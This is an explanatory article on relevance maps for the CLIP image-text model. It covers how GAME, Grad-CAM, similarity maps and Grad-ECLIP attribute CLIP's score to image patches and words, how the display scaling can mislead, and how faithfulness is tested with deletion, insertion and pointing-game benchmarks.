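# What relevance maps show about word composition and abstract concepts in CLIP

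## What is CLIP, and what can a relevance map of it show?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It takes an image and a text and returns a score for how well they match. A photograph of a dog in snow should get a higher score with "a dog in the snow" than with "a plate of pasta". A relevance map is a heat map laid over the image that shows how much each region contributed to the score. Researchers use these maps to study how CLIP handles compound texts, such as "red cube" or "dog behind a pot", and abstract words that name no visible object.

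### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns the image into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the smaller versions), and the text encoder turns the text into a vector of the same length. Neither encoder receives the other's input. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) places CLIP among the "dual-encoder" models, which process each input independently and only then compute a similarity from the two results. In CLIP the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

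S(I, T) = (F_I · F_T) / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

Here F_I is the image vector and F_T is the text vector. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The score therefore lies between −1 and 1, and is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

CLIP computes the image vector without using the text, so the vector is the same whatever text comes with it. For CLIP to distinguish a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere, the image vector must already contain that difference. The text vector must contain the matching difference, in a form that a sum of products can pick up. When a relevance map changes with the text, the image encoder has still done the same computation, and only the final comparison has changed.

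The encoders learn from captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the score of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. The N true pairs lie on its diagonal. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768 the table has more than a billion entries. For image i, the model converts its row of scores into probabilities:

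p(text j | image i) = exp(S_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_ik / τ)

The model also learns τ, a scaling factor. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each image and of the true image for each caption. This contrastive training moves the image and caption in a true pair closer together and those in a false pair further apart.

CLIP's only supervision is which text came with which image, with no labels for objects, regions or colours. The captions in a batch mostly describe quite different pictures, so a batch will seldom contain both "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP can therefore learn bag-of-words behaviour, which means scoring a caption by the concepts it mentions, regardless of how they combine.

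The probabilities also stay the same if the same amount is added to every score in a row, so they depend only on the differences between scores. A single score, such as 0.27, therefore means little without another to compare it with. To classify an image, a user writes one short text per category and picks the category with the highest score.

### Patches, tokens and the class token

Most of the work on relevance maps uses a vision transformer as the image encoder. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design, adapted from language processing, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. In CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear projection turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding to it, which is a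 learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image.

The model then adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. It starts from the same learned values for every picture and is used to collect a summary of the image. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base size, and in each layer self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. After a few layers, a vector that began as a square of brown fur can contain information from the other side of the picture. After the last layer, the model uses the class token's vector as its representation of the image, and CLIP projects that vector into the space that images share with text.

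The text encoder works in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The final vector of the token that marks the end of the sentence becomes the text vector, just as the class token's final vector becomes the image vector.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP does not use the 196 patch vectors from the last layer to compute the score. Replacing them with random numbers at that stage would leave the score unchanged. The patches affect the score only through information that reached the class token in the earlier layers or within the last layer itself. A method for drawing relevance maps has to reconstruct how that information got there, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

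The point holds for versions of CLIP with a class token, but not for every related model. SigLIP 2, a successor from Google DeepMind (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two encoders and the single vector from each. But it has no class token and forms the image vector by attention pooling, a learned weighted combination of the final patch vectors. During training, it judges separately whether each image–text combination in the batch matches, rather than comparing the combinations within each row, and additional training tasks improve the patch vectors. At the same model size, patch size and resolution, Tschannen and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 classifies 78.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 68.3% for the original CLIP. Given a caption from the COCO collection, it ranks the right image first 52.1% of the time, against 33.1%. A finding about composition in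 the 2021 model may therefore not carry over to its successors.

### Where CLIP-type encoders are in use

Search is the most direct use, because a system can compute the vectors for a whole catalogue in advance and compare each new query with them. Zhang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Text*, built a product search model from CLIP's encoders for a catalogue of 8 million items at the retailer Target. They note that words such as "blue" and "modern" can fit products that look nothing alike, depending on the category. "Modern" is also fairly abstract, and in a query either word would normally modify a noun. Pinterest trained its own model of this type on about 890 million images. Beal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinCLIP*, report that dozens of the company's search and recommendation models now use its output. They used OpenAI's original CLIP to remove training pairs whose text fitted the image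 badly.

CLIP's role in image generation has shrunk. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP-style text encoders to interpret the prompt, but Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe a shift to encoders from pure language models, with some generators combining several kinds. In their tests, a modern CLIP-type encoder alone did worse than the best language encoders. Adding it to one of those improved results, but a single strong encoder with a larger adapter (the small network that passes the encoder's output to the generator) could do better than a combination.

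The third use is as the visual component of larger models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA, a well-known open model of this kind, a trained projection layer converts the output of CLIP's image encoder into a form that the language model can take in (*Text-Guided Multi-Scale Frequency Representation Adaptation*, 2026). This remains current practice. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders with three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on eleven benchmarks. The SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families, both descended from CLIP, took most of the top places. The best combination averaged 54.97 points, while the 2021 CLIP, at a lower image resolution, reached 49.76. No encoder trained without text scored above 46.

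Larger models that use CLIP's encoder can inherit its weaknesses. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tong and colleagues suggesting that larger models fail on directions and on numbers of objects because CLIP does. They probably inherit these weaknesses only in part, since models like LLaVA take in the patch vectors rather than the class token's summary, and the patch vectors may hold details that the summary has lost.

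### What a relevance map looks like

Maps of this kind are about as old as CLIP. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) computed relevance maps for several types of transformer that combine images with text. Their method keeps a running table of how much each token has influenced each other token. For models that classify using a class token, they read the map from that token's row. Zhao and colleagues later designed Grad-ECLIP specifically for CLIP.

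Text-to-image relevance gives a value to each region of an image for a fixed text. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao and colleagues map a picture of three toys. For the text "toy", the map highlights all three. Adding a colour adjective before the noun concentrates the highlighting on the toy of that colour, so the map for "red toy" would mainly highlight the red one. The same calculation can also hold the image fixed and give a value to each word. For a photograph captioned "A dog is playing with frisbee", this word importance is highest for "dog" and "frisbee".

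The maps are coarse. A map from ViT-B/16 has only 196 values, and the smooth contours in published figures come from stretching that grid to the size of the photograph. The map also assigns values to places rather than properties. A patch on the red toy is red, part of a toy, and perhaps shiny, and one value covers all of that. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem with bananas. The map for "banana" was strongest on the yellow areas in a photograph, but followed the curved outline in a pencil sketch. They inferred that CLIP relies more on colour than shape when it has both. That is a reasonable guess, but they could only support it by comparing several images.

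### Composition, binding and grounding

The captions "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" contain the same five words, but only the first correctly describes an image of a red cube beside a blue sphere. The captions differ in meaning because of compositionality, which is the dependence of a phrase's meaning on both its words and how they are combined.

This example involves one part of it, binding, which means tying an attribute or a role to the right object. Red belongs to the cube in the first caption and to the sphere in the second. Roles work the same way. "Dog behind a pot" and "pot behind a dog" name the same two objects and the same relation, but differ in which object is behind.

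A single word is grounded if it is reliably linked to what it stands for in the image. "Red" is grounded in CLIP if the score responds to red things across many kinds of picture, and not, for instance, to fire engines of any colour. A model could ground "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" well and still fail to choose between the two captions.

People who work with CLIP sometimes use "compositionality" more loosely. *LiteEmbed* (2026), a paper on adapting CLIP to rare categories, counts the ability to combine "red" and "car" as central to the model's usefulness. This ability only requires that a new combination of familiar words give a useful text vector. A photograph of one red car cannot test binding unless it also shows a second object that the red could belong to.

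### Three questions in one picture

The "red toy" map bears on several questions that are better considered one at a time. It is persuasive because it seems to settle them all at a glance.

*Does CLIP detect the concept?* If CLIP detects red, a text containing "red" should score higher with images that contain something red than with otherwise similar images that don't. A relevance map is weak evidence of detection because it divides up a score without showing whether the score was high or low. If the software scales each map so that its largest value gets the hottest colour, a poor match can look as vivid as a good one.

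*Does it use the right region?* CLIP might give a high score to "skis" because of the snow. Relevance maps were made to answer this question, and they are good evidence as far as they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drives the score. One way to check faithfulness is to erase the warm region and compute the score again. For some words, the right region is not obvious. Zhao and colleagues' map for "standing" was warm on a person's legs but also on some sticks in the snow behind, and they suggest that CLIP may count the sticks as standing too.

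*Does CLIP tie the attribute to the right object?* The "red toy" map is the weakest evidence on this question, although it looks the most convincing. A scorer that doesn't connect the adjective with the noun could give a patch one point for showing part of a toy and one point for showing something red. For "toy", all three toys would get one point. For "red toy", the red one would get two and the others would still get one, so the correct toy would be the hottest area. A scorer that did connect the two words would produce much the same map.

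The two scorers differ when the text "red cube" is paired with an image of a blue cube beside a red sphere. The point-counting scorer gives one point for the cube's shape and one for the sphere's colour, so the image scores at least as high as many that do contain a red cube. A scorer with binding should give the image a lower score because it contains no red cube.

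## How is a map for a given text computed?

CLIP's image vector comes from the class token alone, so a relevance map has to trace that vector back to the patches that contributed to it. The main methods are relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, similarity maps and Grad-ECLIP. They can produce quite different maps for the same image and text because each follows only one part of the computation.

### Attention weights, values and gradients

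In every layer, the image encoder computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it takes the dot product of the class token's query with each token's key, which gives one similarity per token. The softmax function turns these similarities into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The attention output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

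a_i = softmax_i(q_cls · k_i / √C)

o_cls = Σ_i a_i v_i

Here a_i is the attention weight on token i, v_i is that token's value, and C is the number of entries, or channels, in each vector. The layer adds o_cls to the class token's previous vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes the sum. ViT-B/16 runs twelve attention heads in parallel, each with its own share of the channels and its own attention weights.

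The encoder computes all of this without the text, so a map built from attention weights alone is the same for "dog" and "a plate of pasta". This is true of both the last layer's raw attention map and attention rollout, an older method that combines the weights of all the layers.

Most methods use a gradient to make the map depend on the text. The gradient of the score with respect to a quantity inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that quantity changes slightly. If raising one attention weight by 0.01 raises the score by 0.004, the gradient is 0.4. The score depends on the text vector, so a different text gives different gradients. In GAME, Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP, the text affects the map of the image only through these gradients.

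### Relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues devised the method that later papers call GAME, after "Generic Attention-Model Explainability". Its running table, R, has one row and one column for every token. The entry in row m and column n measures how much token n has influenced token m so far. For ViT-B/16, with 196 patches and a class token, the table is 197 × 197. The procedure has five steps:

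1. Set R to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Before the first layer, each token contains only its own information.
2. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight.
3. Set the negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads. This gives one matrix per layer, Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and the plus sign means keeping the positive part.
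4. Update the table: R ← R + ĀR. The first term keeps what each token already had, since the layer adds to the old vector. The second passes on what the other tokens had collected by then.
5. After the last layer, take the class token's row, drop its entry for itself, and arrange the remaining values in the patch grid.

In an example with three patches, patch 1 shows a red cube, patch 2 a blue sphere and patch 3 the floor, and the text is "red cube". In the last layer, two heads have the following weights and gradients in the class token's row. In each head, the remaining weight of 0.1 falls on the class token itself, with a gradient of zero.

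| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weight × gradient | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Head 2, weight × gradient | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 |
| Plain average | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Average of the positive parts | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

GAME uses the last row. In the first head, attention to the blue sphere lowered the score for "red cube", and the sphere's overall effect was also negative. The positive-part step replaces the −0.18 with zero before averaging, so the sphere ends up with a small positive relevance.

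Now suppose that patch 1 took in information from patch 3 in an earlier layer, with an entry of 0.5 in that layer's Ā, and that nothing else mixed. When the last layer updates R, the class token receives 0.12 from patch 1, so patch 3 gains half that amount, 0.06. The final values are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.005 + 0.06 = 0.065. The floor is now more relevant than the sphere, although the class token hardly attended to it directly. Tracking relevance across layers in this way is GAME's main advantage over methods that use a single layer.

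Chefer and colleagues tested GAME on three models that combine or decode inputs and on a plain vision transformer, but not on CLIP. Chefer's code repository, *Transformer MM Explainability*, does include a notebook for CLIP. CLIP needs only the update rule above, because its encoders never attend to each other. The paper's other rules handle attention between image and text.

A script on Hugging Face applies the procedure to all the layers of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, which has a 7 × 7 grid. For a picture of a dog and a cat, it computes one map for "a dog" and another for "a cat". Each map uses the gradient of that text's score before the script compares the two scores, so the map for "a dog" would be the same if the other text were "a zebra". CLIP's training gives meaning only to differences between scores, but each map accounts for a single score, so it doesn't show why "a dog" scored higher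 than "a cat".

GAME also leaves the feed-forward networks out of the table R, although the gradients do pass through them. Its maps reflect the pattern of the attention weights, which are very sparse in CLIP (a few tokens get nearly all the weight). Zhao and colleagues attribute the confusing maps they got from GAME to this sparsity.

### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Grad-CAM dates from 2017 and was designed for convolutional networks, in which every layer keeps a grid of features. It gives each channel one weight, the average over all positions of the gradient of the score with respect to that channel. It then adds up the channels at each position, using these weights, and keeps the positive part:

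α_c = (1/P) Σ_i ∂S/∂x_ic

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c α_c x_ic)

Here x_ic is channel c of the features at position i, P is the number of positions, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Code for CLIP on Hugging Face follows exactly these steps and then enlarges the result to the image's size.

A vision transformer represents an image as a sequence of tokens instead of a grid, so a user has to drop the class token and arrange the patch vectors back into rows and columns. CLIP doesn't use the final patch vectors, so the gradient with respect to them is zero and a map computed from them would be empty. Instructions for a Grad-CAM library on GitHub advise choosing a layer before the final attention block. Zhao and colleagues likewise used the output of the second-to-last layer.

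Averaging the gradient over positions loses information. Suppose that increasing a channel at patch 1 would raise the score by 0.4 per unit, and increasing it at patch 2 would lower the score by 0.4 per unit. The average over those two patches is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map at either patch. The method also has no term for how strongly the class token attends to each patch, so a patch with large features can look relevant even if it gets little attention from the class token in the last layer.

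Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often marked the right object but also unrelated points, and they concluded that the layer features of a vision transformer don't suit it. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) cite similar complaints in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* as their reason for choosing CLIP Surgery instead. In their comparisons, Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the attention heads of the last layer rather than to patch features, so their results and those of Zhao and colleagues are for different procedures.

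### Similarity maps

A simpler method treats each patch as if it were a small image. It takes the projection that CLIP applies to the class token's final vector and applies it to each patch vector. The cosine between each projected vector and the text vector then gives one value per patch, without computing a gradient.

However, CLIP's training never compared patch vectors with texts, and the plain version of this map works badly. The demonstration program in xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery* code begins with such maps, labeled "opposite and noisy". They are opposite because the background often matches the text better than the object does.

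Zhao and colleagues describe MaskCLIP, a 2022 method by Zhou, Loy and Dai, as taking each patch's value vector from the last attention layer, passing it through the linear layers that follow, and comparing the result with the text vector. The last layer therefore doesn't mix information between patches, although the earlier layers already have.

CLIP Surgery goes further and alters the image encoder. xmed-lab attributes the opposite maps to wrong relations between tokens in self-attention, which the changes are meant to correct. The altered model uses the original weight files without further training. A second step, feature surgery, deals with the noise by removing features that different labels share. The demonstration does this with a list of 59 labels, from "airplane" to "wood", so the map for "bench" can depend on which other words are in the list. For a single word such as "shoes",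 the demonstration uses the features of an empty text instead.

To find a person and a bench, the demonstration encodes "person" and "bench" separately, because, according to a comment in the code, the more obvious item in a whole sentence may crowd out the rest. The program then rescales the two maps and averages them. The combined map is additive because the program adds the maps, so it contains no information about how CLIP combines the words.

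As Zhao and colleagues point out, no similarity map uses CLIP's score. A patch may match "dog" very well but have no effect on the score if the class token took no information from it. CLIP Surgery also computes its map with a different network from the one that produced the score. Similarity maps can still be useful for finding objects, which is a different task from explaining a score.

### Grad-ECLIP

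Grad-ECLIP starts from the score and works backwards to the patches. Every layer adds its attention output to the class token, so the token's final vector is roughly its starting value plus the twelve outputs. The score is therefore approximately a sum of partial scores, one per layer. It is not an exact sum because the feed-forward networks and the rescaling of vectors between steps make the operations after each addition not quite linear.

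For the last layer, Zhao and colleagues approximate the score by a weighted sum of the channels of the attention output:

S ≈ Σ_c w_c o_cls[c], with w_c = ∂S/∂o_cls[c]

They choose these weights so that the approximation has the same slope as the true score. Substituting o_cls = Σ_i a_i v_i and changing the order of the sums gives

S ≈ Σ_i (Σ_c w_c a_i v_ic)

The expression in brackets is specific to patch i and serves as that patch's contribution. Two functions can have the same slope but different values, so the contributions don't necessarily add up to the score.

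Zhao and colleagues then make two changes. They found that the attention weights a_i concentrated on so few patches that the map came out the same as raw attention. They therefore replace a_i with λ_i, the query–key similarity rescaled linearly so that the lowest in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. And they keep only the positive part, which gives the final formula:

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

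This example uses the same three patches, with two channels. The similarities in the table already include the division by √C. The channel weights are (2, −1) for "red cube" and (−1, 1) for "blue sphere".

| | Patch 1 (red cube) | Patch 2 (blue sphere) | Patch 3 (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key similarity | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Softmax attention weight | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| λ | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
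| Value vector | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| "red cube": Σ_c w_c v_ic | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| "red cube": after multiplying by λ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **"red cube": map** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "blue sphere": Σ_c w_c v_ic | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| "blue sphere": after multiplying by λ | −0.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| **"blue sphere": map** | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

The similarities and the values are the same for both texts, and only w changes. For "blue sphere", softmax weights would have given patch 2 a relevance of about 0.02, while λ gives it 0.31. The rescaling highlights a region that the class token barely attended to. This makes the map clearer but departs from the weights that CLIP used.

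In the map for "red cube", patches 2 (the sphere) and 3 (the floor) are both zero, for different reasons that the map doesn't show. The sphere's contribution is negative, so the positive-part step sets it to zero. The floor's contribution would be positive, but its λ is zero, as it always is for the patch with the lowest similarity.

Grad-ECLIP is derived differently from the other methods but computes something similar. Since o_cls is a weighted sum of values, the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight a_i is exactly Σ_c w_c v_ic. In the last layer, GAME multiplies this gradient by a_i, while Grad-ECLIP multiplies it by λ_i. If everything after the attention layer were linear, the gradient would also be close to MaskCLIP's score, which is the match between patch i's projected value and the text vector, except for how vector lengths are treated.

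To compute a Grad-ECLIP map, Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer with one head instead of the original twelve. When they kept all twelve, the maps also highlighted the object's surroundings, and maps of single heads highlighted various other regions. They infer that separate heads help CLIP encode context. If so, the cleaner one-head map leaves out context that CLIP uses, which could be the part of interest for a text such as "dog behind a pot".

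For images, Grad-ECLIP also uses only the last layer, because adding earlier layers made the maps less faithful in the paper's tests. A high value on a patch means that information stored at that position raised the score. Some of that information may have come from elsewhere in the picture, because eleven earlier layers have already mixed the patch vectors. Grad-ECLIP doesn't trace these transfers, as GAME's table is meant to do.

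All of these methods are fast enough to run on many images. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and MaskCLIP, 0.02 for GAME and Grad-ECLIP, and 2.9 for CLIP Surgery.

### What the positive-part step removes

Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP add up all the channels at a patch and then set the total to zero if it is negative. GAME sets negative products to zero in each head before it averages the heads. This is why the blue sphere had a relevance of 0.03 in the GAME example, although the plain average of its products was −0.06. A GAME map can therefore be warm on a region that lowered the score overall.

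There are two reasons to discard negative values. First, Chefer and colleagues criticise attention rollout for treating evidence for and against an output alike, so that relevance accumulates where it should cancel. Keeping only positive products at least prevents evidence against the text from counting as evidence for it. Second, dropping negative gradients filters out some spurious contributions from register tokens. These are extra tokens in some vision transformers that correspond to no part of the image. In *LeGrad*, a later gradient method, Bousselham (2025) observes that their positive gradients are close to zero, while informative patches have larger ones.

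Setting negative totals to zero is a serious problem for questions about binding. If the text is "red cube" and the image shows a blue cube beside a red sphere, a model that binds colors to objects should penalize the cube for being blue, while a model that only counts matches would not. This penalty is a negative contribution. If the cube's total stays positive, the penalty only makes the cube somewhat less warm on the map, and if the total is negative, the cube is blank. The map doesn't show in either case that something counted against the text.

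Similarity maps are computed without setting negative values to zero, so a patch can have a negative value if its cosine similarity with the text is negative. However, the usual display methods don't show which values are negative.

### From patches to words

For word importance, the token that marks the end of the sentence replaces the class token. GAME builds R from the text encoder's attention weights and takes the end token's row. In Grad-ECLIP, w becomes the gradient of the score with respect to the end token's attention output, and the method uses the words' values and similarities. If the encoder splits a word into several tokens, the method maps their values back to the word's place in the sentence. Zhao and colleagues treat Grad-CAM, MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery as methods for images only.

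In CLIP's text encoder, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "red cube", the vector at "cube" can include information from "red", but not the reverse. By the last layer, the position of "cube" may hold information about the whole phrase, so a high value there doesn't show that the noun alone mattered.

The number of layers therefore matters for words as well. Grad-ECLIP adds up the maps of the last eight of the twelve text layers, which worked best in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Implementations of Chefer's method also use different numbers of layers, so they can produce different maps for the same image. Zilliz's *Source code for towhee.models.visualization.clip_visualization* (2022), which adapts Chefer's code for a software library, uses only the last layer by default, for both images and texts. The Hugging Face script uses all the image layers.

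Zilliz's program also divides the word values by their sum. Raw values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, as do values of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. When Zhao and colleagues compare words across captions, they divide by the largest value in each sentence, so the top word always gets 1. Either way, the result ranks the words within one caption but doesn't show whether the caption fitted the image.

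### How the colours are set

The last step before a map appears on the screen is to turn its values into colours, and most of the public code does this in the same way. The Hugging Face script for GAME enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels and then computes

displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The lowest value in the map becomes 0 and appears blue, while the highest becomes 1 and appears red. xmed-lab's program also rescales each text's map by that map's own minimum and maximum, as do the display function in Zilliz's *Source code for towhee.models.visualization.transformer_visualization* (2022) and a copy of a widely used Grad-CAM library on Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues' paper describes how they enlarge a Grad-ECLIP map but not how they set its colours.

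The formula turns the values 0.12, 0.03 and 0.065 in the GAME example into 1, 0 and 0.39. If every relevance were a thousand times smaller, the displayed values would be the same, so a poor match can look as vivid as a good one. The formula also exaggerates small differences, so values between 0.90 and 0.92 fill the whole range from blue to red. A map rescaled this way can look blank only if all its values are equal, for instance if the positive-part step has set them all to zero.

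The formula also changes what zero means. The documentation of Zennit, a library for explaining neural networks, says in *Visualizing Results* that this scaling works best when zero has no special meaning. In a signed relevance map, however, zero separates evidence for the text from evidence against it. Zennit also offers a symmetric scale, based on the largest absolute value in the image, which can keep zero at a neutral colour.

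Other programs keep maps comparable. The demonstration program for *Semantic Abstraction Multi-scale Relevancy Extractor*, which builds on Chefer's code, uses a fixed colour range. Values of 0.002 or less get the bottom colour, and values of 0.008 or more get the top one. By default, the program also subtracts the average map over all the labels the user entered, so that each map shows where its label stands out from the others. But a fixed range has to suit the method and the model. All three values in the GAME example are above 0.008 and would get the same colour.

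Sentence Transformers' *Interpretability*, the documentation for a library of search models, recommends the simpler remedy of using one shared range for all the maps being compared. For CLIP, this would mean colouring the maps for "cube" and "red cube" on the same scale and printing the two scores beside them. A reader could then see whether adding "red" raised the relevance of the red cube or only lowered that of everything else.

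## How well do the maps reflect what drives the score?

The methods can produce different maps for the same image and text, and there is no known correct map to compare them with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by degrading parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and measuring how CLIP's output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the pixels with the highest relevance first. If the map is faithful, CLIP's accuracy should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so accuracy should rise quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, credits the deletion and insertion curves to Petsiuk and colleagues.

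Zhao and colleagues ran both tests with ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They computed a map for the name of the true class, changed 0.5% of the pixels at a time, and had CLIP pick a class again after each step. In a 224 × 224 image, 0.5% is about 251 pixels, or roughly one patch. After 100 steps, half of the image had changed. The result of each test is the average accuracy over the 100 steps, and the overall figure is the insertion result minus the deletion result.

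| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 |

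During deletion with Grad-ECLIP's maps, CLIP classified an average of 24.6% of the images correctly, compared with about 68% on intact images. CLIP Surgery does as well as Grad-ECLIP on insertion but worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery's maps highlight all parts of the object almost equally, so the first deletions often miss the pixels that matter most.

Even a random order should give a negative difference in the third column, because more than half of the image is visible throughout most of the deletion test and less than half throughout most of the insertion test. The published tables don't include a random order, so they rank the methods but don't show how much better each one is than chance.

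A second experiment used captioned photographs from COCO. CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, as the images lost or gained pixels. For finding images, with only the top result counted, Grad-ECLIP's difference was 0.033, against 0.010 for MaskCLIP, −0.017 for GAME, −0.037 for CLIP Surgery and −0.069 for Grad-CAM. For finding captions, the differences were 0.051, 0.038, 0.012, −0.061 and −0.101, in the same order. CLIP Surgery, which came second on ImageNet, scored below GAME on both tasks. These differences are the paper's insertion figures minus its deletion figures, because its table seems to have two columns of differences in the wrong order.

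Grad-ECLIP's advantage with the full captions in COCO depends heavily on λ, the rescaled similarity it uses instead of CLIP's own attention weights. Without any such weighting, the difference on COCO image search falls from 0.033 to 0.001. On ImageNet it falls only from 0.137 to 0.118, which is still better than every other method.

For word importance, Zhao and colleagues deleted or inserted one word at a time, over five steps. In image search, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.100 on deletion and 0.129 on insertion, and GAME did slightly worse, with 0.108 and 0.115. The researchers chose the number of text layers using the same COCO captions, which may give Grad-ECLIP a slight advantage.

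These tests provide little evidence about binding, because the wrong answers are other ImageNet classes or the captions of other photographs, and a bag-of-words scorer could usually pick the right one. The tests also measure whether the right text scores higher than the wrong ones, whereas each map explains the score of a single text.

### The pointing game

The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of a map falls inside the outline of the named object. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlines, covering 919 categories. Grad-ECLIP's hottest point was inside the outline 89.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for CLIP Surgery, 47.1% for GAME and 18.5% for Grad-CAM.

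The test uses only the peak of each map. When Zhao and colleagues measured the share of a map's total heat inside the object's outline, GAME (0.444) scored higher than CLIP Surgery (0.398). When they treated each map as a tracing of the object and measured the overlap, CLIP Surgery (0.347) scored higher than Grad-ECLIP (0.287), because its maps tend to fill in the whole object.

Good localisation is also different from faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A map can outline an object that did not contribute to the score. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives the example of a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams. CLIP names it correctly, but the paper's analysis suggests that it does so from the surrounding water. A faithful map of that photograph would highlight the water and fail the pointing game, while a map that outlined the bird would pass.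 The table shows the same split on a larger scale, with GAME scoring higher than MaskCLIP on pointing but lower on insertion minus deletion.

When a peak misses the object, the error may come from either the map or CLIP, and the pointing game can't distinguish between them. Since an ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, a method could also do well by marking whatever stands out, even if its maps depend little on the text.

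### Do the maps help people predict CLIP?

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Each person judged five images without maps and then five with Grad-ECLIP's explanations. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. Random guessing would give 50%.

That is a gain from about 3.4 correct answers out of five to 4.0, or 21 more correct answers in 170 over the whole study. The reported result, t(33) = 1.904 with p = 0.032, matches a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study used ten images, so the result could also depend on which images were in the set.

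A bigger problem is that the condition with maps always came second, so that seeing explanations could not influence the first round. By then the participants had already practised on five images and seen examples of CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues swapped the images between the two conditions, which rules out an easier second set but not the effect of practice. A control group that did both rounds without maps would have separated the effect of practice from that of the maps. The study also didn't include maps from any other method, so it can't show that people benefited from Grad-ECLIP's faithfulness in particular.

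### The trouble with damaged images

Deletion and insertion produce images unlike those in CLIP's training data. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, deletion replaces pixels with random noise, and insertion adds the original pixels to a blank canvas. If accuracy falls during deletion, the cause may be the loss of relevant pixels or the noise that replaced them.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network had failed largely because the images were unlike those it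 was trained on.

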